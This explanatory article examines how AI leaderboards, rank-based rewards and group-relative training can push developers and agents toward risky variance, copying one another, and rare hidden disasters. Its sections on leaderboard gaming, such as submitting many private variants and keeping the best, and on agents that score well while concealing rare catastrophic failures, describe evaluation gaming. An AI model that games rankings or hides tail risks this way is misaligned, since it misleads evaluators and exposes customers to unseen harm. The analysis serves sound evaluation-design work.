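# Ranking AI agents and developers against their peers, and the incentive to take correlated tail risks

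## What relative evaluation and correlated tail risk are

Relative performance evaluation means judging or paying competitors by how their results compare with their peers'. A shop uses it when it gives a bonus to the week's top salesperson, and a regulator uses it when it caps one water company's prices based on the others' costs. A *rank-order contest* is a stricter form in which only the order of results decides the rewards, so a narrow win earns the same reward as a wide one. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now work under both. Public leaderboards rank their models by score or by wins against one another, and customers and investors read these rankings.

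For about fifty years, economists have studied how this kind of comparison affects people. It can be a cheap way to get more effort from them, but under some conditions it can also reward gambling, including gambles that carry *tail risk*, a small chance of a very large loss. Tail risk is correlated when such losses tend to hit many competitors at the same time, and customers of a failed product may then have no working alternative.

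### Developers, agents and sampled answers

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that users had submitted more than 10 million votes by June 2026. Arena converts the votes into ratings on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings gives the expected *win rate*, which is the share of comparisons in which voters prefer one model to the other.

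The score gaps between top models are small. In the table for 16 to 22 November 2026, reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and a model in joint 18th place had 1,490. On the usual Elo formula, the leader would win about 55% of votes against that model. Places seven to ten were within 2 points of each other, so votes between any two of those models would be close to even. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a statistical audit of 14 benchmarks, found that 12 of them had more than one model in the leading tier. A model's rank also depends on which other models are included. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which studied rankings from preference votes, found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because of the presence of a single other model.

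Evaluators also compare AI agents. An agent is a program in which a model takes many steps, such as writing and running code, towards a goal. Arena keeps a separate ranking for agents. Other tests put agents into the same game or market, where one agent's gain may be another's loss.

A less visible kind of comparison happens during training. In group relative policy optimisation, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to the same question and a grader scores each one. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. An answer that scores 60 therefore becomes more likely if the group averages 50, but less likely if the group averages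 70.

A high rank brings developers customers above all, and customers can leave quickly. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of openly released models, put Meta's share of usage on inference platforms, the services that run such models for customers, at 37.4% in January 2025 and at zero by August, after the release of Llama 4. The drop shows how much a developer can lose in a few months, but it doesn't establish that a lower rank drove the customers away. Attention also brings funding. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as "influencing funding, launches, and PR cycles". Investors valued Arena itself at $3.1 billion in October 2026, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) links the demand for independent evaluation to companies that want benchmarks for choosing among models and agents. A high rank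 also brings status. According to *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use leaderboards, claims to the best score in a field shape what researchers work on next.

For an agent or a sampled answer, the prize is being selected. Developers deploy the agent that came out ahead, and training reinforces the answer that beat its group. If risky behaviour scores well, selection spreads it as breeding spreads a trait, even if no model wants to win.

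### The case for comparison

An employer can see a worker's result but often cannot see how hard the worker tried, and the result also depends on luck. Bengt Holmström writes the result as x = e + ε, where e is effort and ε is everything outside the worker's control. His *informativeness principle*, restated in his Nobel lecture (Holmström (2016), *Pay For Performance and Beyond*), holds that an additional signal is valuable for setting pay if and only if it provides information about the worker's effort that the result does not. A colleague's result can meet that condition even though the worker has no influence over it. If the same outside event affected both results, the colleague's result is evidence about that event, and so about how much of the worker's own result was luck.

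The gain is easy to calculate. Split the luck into two parts, so that competitor i's result is

x_i = e_i + θ + ε_i

where θ is a *common shock*, an event that moves the results of all competitors together, and ε_i is luck that affects competitor i alone. Let θ have variance τ² and each ε have variance σ². An employer who looks at x_i by itself faces noise of τ² + σ². Subtracting one peer's result removes θ but brings in the peer's own luck, which leaves noise of 2σ². Comparison with a single peer thus gives a cleaner measure whenever τ² is larger than σ². With the average of n peers as the yardstick, the noise falls to σ²(1 + 1/n), and comparison wins whenever τ² exceeds σ²/n. A large field makes even a modest common shock worth removing.

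For example, if some of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, every model loses points, and a buyer who knows only one model's score will underrate that model. A buyer who knows all the scores can still see which models did better.

Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded from this reasoning that "competition per se is worthless" and that comparing workers is useful only for extracting information. A survey by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, works out when comparison helps, using two workers who each succeed or fail. If their results are positively correlated, the employer does best to reward a worker for succeeding where the other failed, because that is better evidence of effort than succeeding where the other also succeeded. If the results are independent, the comparison adds nothing. If they are negatively correlated,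 the employer should pay the two as a team.

Holmström himself warns that workers with several tasks may neglect the ones that aren't compared, and that colleagues who compete may stop helping each other or may collude. A developer whose rank depends on users' votes has a similar reason to neglect whatever users cannot notice in a short exchange.

Rank-order contests throw away more information than Holmström's comparison does, since they ignore the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that they can work well all the same. Two workers each choose a level of skill μ, at a cost C(μ) that rises ever more steeply. Each one's output is μ plus luck. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂. A little more skill raises the chance of winning by g(0), the probability density of a tie in luck when both have chosen the same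 skill, so each worker keeps investing until

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0).

Effort depends on the gap between the prizes, while their level affects only whether anyone enters. If a unit of output is worth V, effort is efficient when its marginal cost C′(μ) equals V, which happens when the gap is V/g(0). For normally distributed luck with standard deviation σ, this gap is about 3.5σV, so prizes must be more unequal when luck plays a larger part. Both workers invest the same amount, so luck alone determines the winner and each wins half the time. If the workers are indifferent to risk, their effort is still as efficient as under payment per unit of output. Rank is also often easier to observe than output, and any error that affects both workers equally does not change the ranking.

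This good news depends on two assumptions that may not hold for AI. The first is that firms set the gap between prizes, and those that set it too wide provoke wasteful effort and lose their workers to firms that narrow it. Nobody sets the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard, and there is no reason to expect it to be efficient. The second assumption matters even more here. Lazear and Rosen state in a footnote that "the worker has no choice over" σ, which means that workers choose their average performance but not how much their results vary. Hans Hvide later modelled contestants who choose both, and found that prizes for rank can then favour risk over effort.

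### One flaw or five

Suppose that five models serve the same kind of customer, and that each fails badly on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all five fail together with probability 0.01⁵, or 1 day in 10 billion, about once in 27 million years. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, the models fail together on 1 day in 100, three or four times a year. If the shared flaw causes only a tenth of each model's failures, they still fail together on about 1 day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years.

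| Source of the failures | A given model fails | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate flaws | 1% of days | 4.9% of days | 1 day in 10 billion |
| One tenth from a shared flaw | 1% of days | 4.5% of days | 1 day in 1,000 |
| One shared flaw | 1% of days | 1% of days | 1 day in 100 |

The first column of figures is the same in every row, so an evaluator who tests each model separately would get the same answer in all three cases. The rows differ in *correlation*, the tendency of two results to move together. It is 0 when the results have no linear relation and 1 when they move in lockstep. For any two of the models, it is 0 in the top row, about 0.1 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. Even a correlation as small as 0.1 makes a joint failure ten million times as likely in this example as it would be if the models failed independently.

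The more the models share the flaw, the fewer days have at least one failure. Even so, customers who can switch models would much prefer the top row, because four models still work on nearly every day that has a failure.

Subtracting a peer's result removes the common shock θ from the measure, which is fair to a competitor who could do nothing about θ. But it also removes a shared failure. When all five models fail equally badly, their ranking stays the same. This is harmless if the shock is bad weather or a badly written test. It becomes a problem if developers could have chosen models without the shared flaw, because the ranking doesn't reward that choice until the flaw causes damage.

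### Three effects with different causes

Ranking could raise risk in three ways, and the words "risk-taking" tend to blur them.

The way prizes vary by rank can encourage competitors to take gambles that make their results more variable. When first prize is much larger than second, and fifth is little larger than tenth, a competitor in the middle gains a lot from an unusually good result and loses little from an unusually bad one. The gamble may be fully visible and carry no risk of disaster.

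A practice that improves the score almost every time but fails terribly once in a thousand trials will usually look excellent when the reward is given. Its record may even look steadier than that of a safer competitor. Prizes for rank can make such a practice more tempting, but a bonus for a high absolute score also creates the temptation if it is paid before the loss appears.

Competitors come to share risks because one that copies its peers cannot fall far behind them, whatever happens. The economist Raghuram Rajan warned in 2005 that fund managers whose investors compare them with their peers have reason both to hide tail risk and to herd, or copy each other's choices.

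These incentives can conflict, because rewards for winning encourage competitors to take different approaches, while fear of falling behind encourages them to imitate each other. If two competitors' results each have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the gap between them has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose a developer trails its rival by 10 points on average, σ is also 10, and results are normally distributed. Its chance of finishing ahead is about 24% if the results are independent, but just over 1% if it imitates the rival enough to raise ρ to 0.9. A trailing developer that wants first place should therefore try something different, while the leader would prefer that everyone do the same thing.

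*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, also separates related problems. It places undesirable dispositions from competition under "selection pressures", and homogeneity and correlated failures under "network effects".

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Ranking could change behaviour, increase tail risk, and make failures coincide. The first effect is the easiest to test, but it does not imply the other two. For instance, a developer might respond to a leaderboard by making its model's answers longer and more flattering, with no effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

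Mathematical models show what follows if competitors care about certain rewards and have certain choices, but not whether anyone is in that position. Experiments with people give the best evidence of cause and effect, because the experimenter can randomly assign some participants to be paid by rank and others by output. However, the sums are usually small, and experiments can't expose participants to real ruin. Records of investment funds and banks include cases of real ruin, but causes are harder to identify in them because managers and firms partly choose how they are paid, crises are few, and much else changes during them.

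For AI, leaderboard records show which models developers submit, how often, and how scores change afterwards. They seldom record harm, and the scores are noisy. *SOTA or Luck?* corrected the top model's score by more than one percentage point in 7 of its 14 benchmarks to account for the luck involved in finishing first. In tests of AI agents, a researcher can keep the model fixed and change only the reward, which isolates the effect of rewarding a high rank, but the setting is artificial. Comparisons of different models' mistakes directly measure how often failures coincide. However, those models may also share training data, methods and suppliers, so their failures could coincide often even if ranking played no part.

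## Why prizes for rank reward variable performance

In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers choose their average performance but not how much their results vary. When competitors can choose both, a contest that rewards only rank can encourage them to make their results more variable, because a competitor who loses badly gets the same as one who loses narrowly.

### The underdog effect

Take two competitors whose results are independent and normally distributed, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Competitor 1 wins if the difference between the results is above zero. That difference is also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂², so

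P(1 wins) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose that competitor 1 is one unit behind on average and that both standard deviations are 1. Its chance of winning is Φ(−1/√2), or 24%. If it raises its standard deviation to 3 without changing its average, the chance rises to Φ(−1/√10), or about 38%. Even if the extra spread lowered its average by 1.2 units, it would still win 24% of the time. The higher standard deviation also raises the chance of a result at least five units below the competitor's own average from about 1 in 3.5 million to about 1 in 21, but the size of a loss doesn't affect the prize.

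The leader has the opposite incentive. It starts with a 76% chance of winning, which would drop to 62% if it raised its own standard deviation to 3 and rise to 84% if it could remove all variation from its results. This is the *underdog effect*, in which more spread in either competitor's results raises the weaker one's chance of winning, though never above 50%.

Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, advise contestants in a weak position to maximize variability, whether the weakness comes from low average ability, a handicap or poor results in earlier rounds. They find that a moderate level of variability is sometimes best for contestants that are neither clearly weak nor clearly strong.

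### Why equal rivals gamble too

The formula gives two equal rivals a 50% chance each of winning, whatever their spreads. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) nevertheless found that equal rivals take too much risk and make too little effort, because effort is a burden to them.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, the marginal cost of effort equals the prize gap times g(0), the probability density at zero of the difference between two contestants' luck. If their luck is independent and normally distributed with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, g(0) is 1/√(2π(σ₁² + σ₂²)), which shrinks as either standard deviation grows. When luck matters more, a little extra effort is less likely to change who wins, so it is worth less.

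In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto model two rivals who first choose how much risk to take, then see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. If either rival takes more risk, both cut their effort by the same amount, so each still wins half the time but works less.

Suppose the winner gets 6, the loser gets nothing, and effort of μ costs μ²/2. Each rival can choose a standard deviation of 1 or 3.

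| Standard deviations | Effort of each | Cost of the effort | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.69 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 2.71 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2.84 |

Each rival earns more by choosing a spread of 3, whatever the other does, so both choose it. The organiser pays the same prize money but gets a third of the effort. If the rivals could raise their spreads without limit, their effort would fall towards zero.

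The argument relies on each rival seeing the other's gamble and reducing effort in response. AI developers see each other's released models and published scores, but usually not the research bets behind them, so this mechanism is probably weaker among them than in the theoretical model. The argument also relies on rivals knowing they are equal. Jacober and Santos-Pinto show that competitors who greatly overrate their own ability all believe they are ahead, and so choose low risk. Unless their overconfidence is extreme, they also work harder than realistic competitors would.

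### Ten contestants and one prize

With more than two equally able contestants, one can improve its chance of winning just by making its results more variable. Suppose ten contestants have the same average score and a standard deviation of 1, so that each wins the single prize 10% of the time. A contestant that raises its standard deviation to 3 wins about 31% of the time, and at 10 it wins about 44%. With an enormous spread it wins almost half the time, because its score almost always lands far above or far below the other nine, with equal odds. A contestant that always scored the average would win only when all nine others fell below it, which happens once in 512 contests.

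Higher variance can therefore improve a contestant's chance of winning even when it lowers average performance. The contestant that tripled its standard deviation could lose about 2.4 units of average performance before its chance of winning fell back to 10%, and that is a very large handicap among otherwise equal contestants.

The other nine can do the same. Once all ten have a standard deviation of 3, each again wins one time in ten, but their results are three times as variable as before. A contestant that then returned to its original standard deviation would win only about 1% of the time.

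Now suppose that all but the last of the ten contestants win a prize. The wild contestant comes last almost half the time, and the steady one only once in 512 contests. In *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004) give the general rule that a riskier distribution is better when fewer than half the contestants win, and a safer one is better when more than half do. So a leaderboard is likely to encourage gambling if customers care only about the top model, and steadiness if they rule out only the worst few.

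### How the prizes are divided

Prizes usually differ by rank, and contestants can choose the shape of a gamble as well as its size. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) models a contest with both features. Each player privately watches a number that starts at x₀ and moves randomly up and down, staying at zero if it gets there, and decides when to stop it. The organiser ranks the players by their final numbers and pays them by rank. A player who continues might finish with a higher number but runs a growing risk of ruin, much like a fund manager who keeps betting.

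If the random movement has no trend and the last-ranked player gets nothing, the highest level anyone plays for is x₀ times the ratio of the top prize to the average prize. Nutz and Zhang's formulas give the following for ten players who start at 100.

| | One prize for the winner | Equal prizes for all but the last |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible result | 1,000 | 111 |
| Average result | 100 | 100 |
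| Chance that a player loses more than half | 72% | 6% |
| Expected result of the best player | 526 | 111 |

The average is the same in both columns, but with a single prize, half the players end up with less than 2. Nutz and Zhang prove that moving prize money towards the higher ranks always makes results riskier in this sense and makes players gamble for longer. It also lowers average performance if the numbers tend to drift downwards, because players stay longer in a losing game, and raises it if they tend to drift upwards.

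Winner-takes-all always gives the highest expected result for the best player, even when the gambling loses money on average. A buyer who can pick the best of ten prototypes may therefore welcome the extra risk, but an investor with money in ten funds would not, because all ten results affect them. When there is no trend, an organiser who cares about the fifth-best of the ten players should reward the top seven equally.

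In *Winning ways* (2024), Fang, Ke and colleagues allow contestants to choose any distribution of results that has a given average and never falls below zero. Gaba and colleagues had considered only symmetric gambles, for which contestants jump from no risk to maximum risk as the share of winners drops below one half. With lopsided gambles available, risk no longer jumps at that point. It increases a little whenever prize money shifts from a middle rank to a higher one, or when contestants are added without adding prizes. If most contestants win identical prizes, they choose results that are usually slightly above average and occasionally very poor. In the right-hand column of the table, for example, half the players finish at almost exactly 111, but a few lose nearly everything. A contest that discourages large gambles for first place can still leave some risk of a very bad result.

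Cutting the top prize does not always reduce risk-taking. Fang and colleagues point out that if the organiser gives that money to whoever comes last, contestants lose less by failing and may gamble more.

Gambling also makes the ranking less informative. A model whose average score is one unit higher than another's wins 76% of the time when the standard deviation of each model's scores is 1, but 59% when it is 3. *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2022) makes this point about promotions. When many candidates compete for a few posts, they take large risks, which makes performance a poorer guide to ability, so lowering the standard for promotion can lead to better people being promoted.

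### When risk has a price

In most of these models, a contestant can make its results more variable without lowering their average. *How competition propels scientific risk-taking* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, scientists choose between safe projects and risky ones that are worth more if they succeed, and a failed project is worth nothing. Prizes go to the most valuable results. When there are very many contestants and a quarter of them win prizes, everyone chooses a project with a 25% chance of success.

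This result doesn't depend on how much more the risky project is worth, because only the order of values counts. If a success there were worth just 1% more than a safe project, everyone in the contest would still choose it, and the expected value of their work would fall by about three quarters. Rewarding success regardless of rank weakens the effect. Suppose any success earns a scientist a reward of 1 and a prize adds another 1. If there are prizes for a quarter of the field, half the scientists choose a safe project and the other half choose one with a 50% chance of success.

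Other models contradict Hvide's prediction of low effort. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that winner-takes-all prizes produce the most effort for a wide range of cost functions. The predictions differ because the models set different limits on how low a contestant can score. In Kim and colleagues' model, contestants can take any fair gamble, meaning one that leaves their average score unchanged, but they can't score below zero. A contestant who wants a one in ten chance of scoring 100 must therefore work hard enough to average at least 10. In a model with normally distributed luck, scores can fall below zero, so a contestant can balance a chance of a very high score with an equal chance of a very low one, without any effort.

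*Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each contestant chooses a probability distribution over results, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. For a broad class of cost functions, more unequal prizes make results higher on average and riskier.

Theorists disagree much more about how prizes for rank affect effort than about how they affect variability. The effect on effort can depend on the kind of luck involved. In *Success functions in large contests*, Azrieli and Chambers (2024) hold the total prize money and the distribution of luck fixed. With normally distributed luck, concentrating the money on fewer winners raises effort. With heavy-tailed luck, where extreme values are fairly common, effort is highest with an intermediate share of winners, because a place at the very top depends too much on luck. *Hail Mary Pass*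 (2023), which models contestants who may take a risky step to catch up or to pre-empt a rival, finds winner-takes-all best only if the organiser's budget is small.

### Can an AI developer choose its spread?

A developer's results can vary between releases or between the answers of a single release, and the two kinds of variation affect its ranking differently. Arena's ratings are based on large numbers of votes, which average out the variation between answers. Erratic answers could still raise a weak model's win rate against a stronger one from 24% to 38%, as in the two-player example, cutting its Elo deficit from about 200 points to about 88, but they could not take it past its rival. To overtake, a trailing developer has to gamble on the release itself, for example by trying an unproven training method instead of refining its last model. Unlike competitors in the theoretical models, it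 cannot set σ to an exact figure, but it can choose the less certain project.

A failed training run uses up computing time that could have improved the existing model, and a poor release may lose customers. A developer in fifth place has good reason to be careful if falling to fifteenth would lose it many customers. But a developer can decide not to release a failed model, which avoids the worst public results and makes a risky training run more attractive.

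A developer can also raise its chance of coming first without widening its spread, by submitting several variants and counting only the best, as some have done with private versions on Arena. Suppose ten developers are equally good, nine submit one model each, and the tenth submits m variants with independent results. Each of the m + 9 results is equally likely to be the highest, so the tenth developer comes first with probability m/(m + 9), which is 53% with ten variants and 92% with a hundred. Widening the spread of a single entry can never raise its chance above half. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54σ above the mean and varies less than a single draw, so the developer looks both better and steadier than its rivals.

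In practice, variants often share a base model, so their scores are not independent. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.9, the expected gain from picking the best of ten shrinks to about 0.49σ, so a developer with many entries has a reason to make them differ. If the variants differ in real quality, picking the best is ordinary product development and users benefit. If they differ mainly in luck on the test, the developer gains a higher rank without a better model.

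Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model how many draws competitors will pay for. Each of N players draws at a cost c until a result is good enough to submit, and the best submission wins a prize W. In equilibrium, each draw is good enough with probability Nc/W. With ten players and a draw costing a thousandth of the prize, each player draws 100 times on average, and together they spend the full value of the prize. Dividing the prize among several of the higher ranks changes nothing as long as the last player gets nothing, unlike in Nutz and Zhang's result. Ozdenoren and Erkurt mention AI laboratories that tune model architectures as a similar case, but note that a laboratory's earnings also depend on quality itself and that several firms can profit.

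Group relative policy optimisation compares sampled answers by how much their scores differ, so it is not a rank-order contest. If a risky kind of answer has the same average score as a safe one, training discourages its failures about as strongly as it encourages its successes. Variable performance would be an advantage if the training program kept only the best answer in each group. It is also an advantage when a developer runs several agents on a task and deploys whichever scores highest.

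## Why ranked competitors can hide rare disasters

Rewarding competitors by rank limits how much each can lose. The one in last place gets the same reward whether it lost by one point or caused a disaster. The management magazine strategy+business gives the example of fund managers who earn a bonus only if they finish in the top half of their field. A manager who finishes just below the middle and one who finishes last both get no bonus.

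Competitors can exploit this floor by making their results vary wildly, but that is easy to notice. A gamble that almost always brings a small gain and very rarely a large loss is much harder to spot.

### First place with a negative average

Suppose an agent loses 5,000 points on one task in 1,000 and earns 1 point on each of the others. Its average is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 5,000, or about −4 points per task. Nine rival agents work more carefully and earn 0.9 points on every task. An evaluator ranks all ten by their total score on a test of 300 tasks.

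The careful agents score 270. The risky agent has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of completing the test without a failure. When it does, it scores 300 and comes first. In the other 26% of tests it comes last. Over many tests, its average rank is about 3.3 out of 10, even though its average score is about −1,200.

The size of the loss hardly affects the ranking. A single failure drops the risky agent below its rivals if it loses more than 29 points, and any further loss leaves the ranking unchanged. If a failure lost 50 points, the risky policy would average 0.95 points per task and would be the better choice. If a failure lost 5,000 points, the policy would be ruinous for anyone who relied on it. The agent's record of first and last places would be the same in both cases, however many tests the evaluator ran. Adding up the scores would reveal the difference once enough failures had occurred. A leaderboard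 based on win rates hides the problem even more, because it compares agents task by task and the risky agent beats a careful one on 99.9% of tasks.

Contest theory explains why a competitor might choose such a policy. In *Skewing the odds*, Noe and Fang (2015) found that when a contestant's average result is fixed, rewards for rank favor small wins and large losses. Catonini (2015), in a discussion of their paper, explained that a contestant's worst results lose anyway, so making them as bad as possible lets the contestant improve the results that can win while keeping the same average.

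A contestant who accepts a rare disaster can score higher the rest of the time, and the worse the disaster can be, the higher those scores can go. Suppose a contestant's results must average 100 and it accepts a disaster one time in 1,000. If results cannot fall below zero, it can score only about 100.1 the rest of the time. If the disaster can take the result down to −10,000, the usual score rises to about 110, and at −100,000 it rises to about 200. Fang and colleagues assume that scores cannot fall below zero. For investment funds, they justify this by limited liability, because a fund's investors cannot lose more than they invested. The damage an AI agent can do with access to a company's systems has no comparable limit. The agent could destroy data worth far more than all the work it has ever done.

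In their model, a contest most strongly encourages gambles with rare, very bad results when it punishes only last place. They therefore predict that young fund managers, who mainly worry about losing their jobs, will choose portfolios prone to rare large losses, while senior managers competing for new investors will prefer portfolios with rare large gains.

### What a clean test proves

An agent that fails each task independently with probability p completes n tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n tasks without a failure, an evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not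 yet seen a particular complication, for n above 30.

| Tasks in the test | Chance that the risky agent shows no failure | Upper limit on the failure rate after a clean test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 0.1% |

An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure could therefore still fail on 1% of tasks, and at that rate it would lose 49 points per task on average. It would be a better choice than its careful rivals only if it failed less than once in about 50,000 tasks. Confirming that by the rule of three takes 150,000 tasks in a row without a failure.

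The upper limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using it in further calculations for the sake of caution can backfire, and they advise combining the test result with other knowledge. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends on the starting assumption. If all failure rates from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 300 clean tasks is 1 in 302. The Jeffreys prior, another standard assumption, gives 1 in 602. Either figure would rule out the risky agent, but an engineer who knew that the agent could not touch live data might reasonably assume a much lower rate at the start.

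The rule also assumes that the evaluator recognises every failure and that the test tasks resemble the ones the agent will meet in use. Once a developer has fixed the failures it found, it faces the harder problem of estimating how likely the agent is to fail in a new way. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) offer a method that lets the developer check the evidence after every session and stop testing once it is strong enough. They applied it to records of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95% confidence that the next session had less than a 10% chance of showing a new kind of failure, a threshold 100 times the risky agent's failure rate.

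The amount of repeated use that a clean test record covers can also depend on whether a failure erases the agent's progress. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests for dangerous abilities, where the agent's success is the bad outcome. Suppose a harmful task has four steps and the agent fails all ten test attempts at each step. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the first step, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 single-step attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports the same limit for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test.

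### Imitating skill by selling insurance

Hedge fund investors face a similar problem, because many funds report their returns without disclosing how they earned them. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) showed that a manager with no skill can exploit this to earn fees meant for skilled managers. For example, the manager can sell what is in effect insurance against a rare event, since the premiums look like profit until the event happens.

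An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), illustrates this with an invented manager, Oz, who starts with $100 million. Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens within the year. The fair price is $100,000 each. Oz can sell 111 contracts and still have enough to pay every buyer from the fund and the proceeds, all of which he keeps in government bonds that yield 4%. Nine times out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund gains 15.5% in the year. Otherwise Oz pays out $111 million and his investors keep only the interest, about $4.5 million. He charges the customary fees of 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bond rate. Over five years he can expect to collect more than $19 million in fees, and he has a 59% chance of avoiding a crash.

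A simple bound shows how far such imitation can go. Suppose a fund starts at 1 and the manager wants it to reach X, measured relative to an ordinary investment. A manager without skill can only make fair bets, which leave the fund's expected value at 1. If the fund reaches X with probability q and can never be worth less than zero, then qX cannot exceed 1, so

q ≤ 1/X.

The manager reaches this limit by arranging the bets so that investors lose everything if the bets fail. For a manager imitating someone who beats the market by 10% a year for five years, X = 1.1⁵ = 1.61, so the limit is 1/1.61, or 62%. Foster and Young's draft gives the same figure, and their other results follow from the same formula.

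| Extra return imitated each year | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

A very high return over a very long period is therefore good evidence of skill, but a modest advantage is easy to fake for years. More frequent reports do not make faking harder, because a manager who has to match the target every day takes a smaller risk each day. With a 10% annual target, the chance of lasting five years is still 62%. Skilled managers can also use the method to inflate their real returns.

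### Deferred bonuses, clawbacks and penalties

A manager who fakes returns can still collect a bonus even if it is deferred for ten years. Suppose the bonus is a single payment of 20% of the gain above the market, and the market doubles in that time. By faking an extra 3% a year, the manager has a 74% chance of receiving 13.8% of the fund's original value. A clawback, which lets investors recover a bonus after a later loss, would recover nothing in those cases if it expired after the same ten years. Young (2008) made a similar point in *Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency*, replying to Rajan's suggestion to defer bonuses until investors could be reasonably sure that the returns were real. If imitators faked 5% a year, about 60% would still collect after ten years, and Young thought that a long enough delay would be impractical.

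Requiring managers to put their own money into the fund adds little protection. The manager's money is in the same fair bet as everyone else's, so the bet doesn't change its expected value, and the manager still collects fees from the other investors.

Any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled imitators who are indifferent to risk will also keep out skilled managers. Suppose each manager must deposit $10 million and forfeits it if the fund collapses. A skilled manager who can earn 61% over five years could have made $6.1 million by investing the deposit privately, and so will want a fee of more than that. An unskilled manager who collects the fee 62% of the time and loses the deposit 38% of the time comes out ahead on average if the fee is above 0.38 × $10 million / 0.62, which is also about $6.1 million.

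Foster and Young (2010) accept that postponed bonuses and clawbacks bring the interests of managers and investors somewhat closer. But they prove that no payment scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones using past returns alone. They conclude that managers can still game postponed bonuses and clawbacks unless investors can also see their positions and strategies. In *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, Makarov and Plantin (2015) look for contracts that would discourage managers from gambling.

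### What carries over to AI

Leaderboards don't pay bonuses, but reputation can have the same effect. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) models fund managers who may sell insurance against disasters because the premiums make them look skilled in normal times. Some do so even if investors would later reward managers who had protected them, since protection is expensive and hurts a manager's reputation until the disaster comes. Similarly, a developer whose agent double-checks every dangerous action loses speed and perhaps rank. A coding agent that deletes old files without making a copy finishes sooner, and the missing copy almost never matters.

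The comparison with funds is imperfect. Developers have no options market to set the exact probability and size of a failure, and their gambles need not be fair, as the policy that loses 4 points per task shows. The 1/X limit also applies only if a fund can't lose more than it has. An agent can do far more damage than its work is worth, so a developer could fake an advantage with a much smaller chance of exposure than Oz faced.

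A developer can learn much more about an agent than an investor can about a fund, because the investor sees only one history of returns, while the developer can run the same agent thousands of times, read its logs and stage emergencies. But very rare failures are still hard to find this way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that with a billion users, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. Their method estimates such probabilities with far less computation than ordinary sampling, but someone has to specify in advance which event to look for. Customers who see only a leaderboard are in much the same position as Oz's investors.

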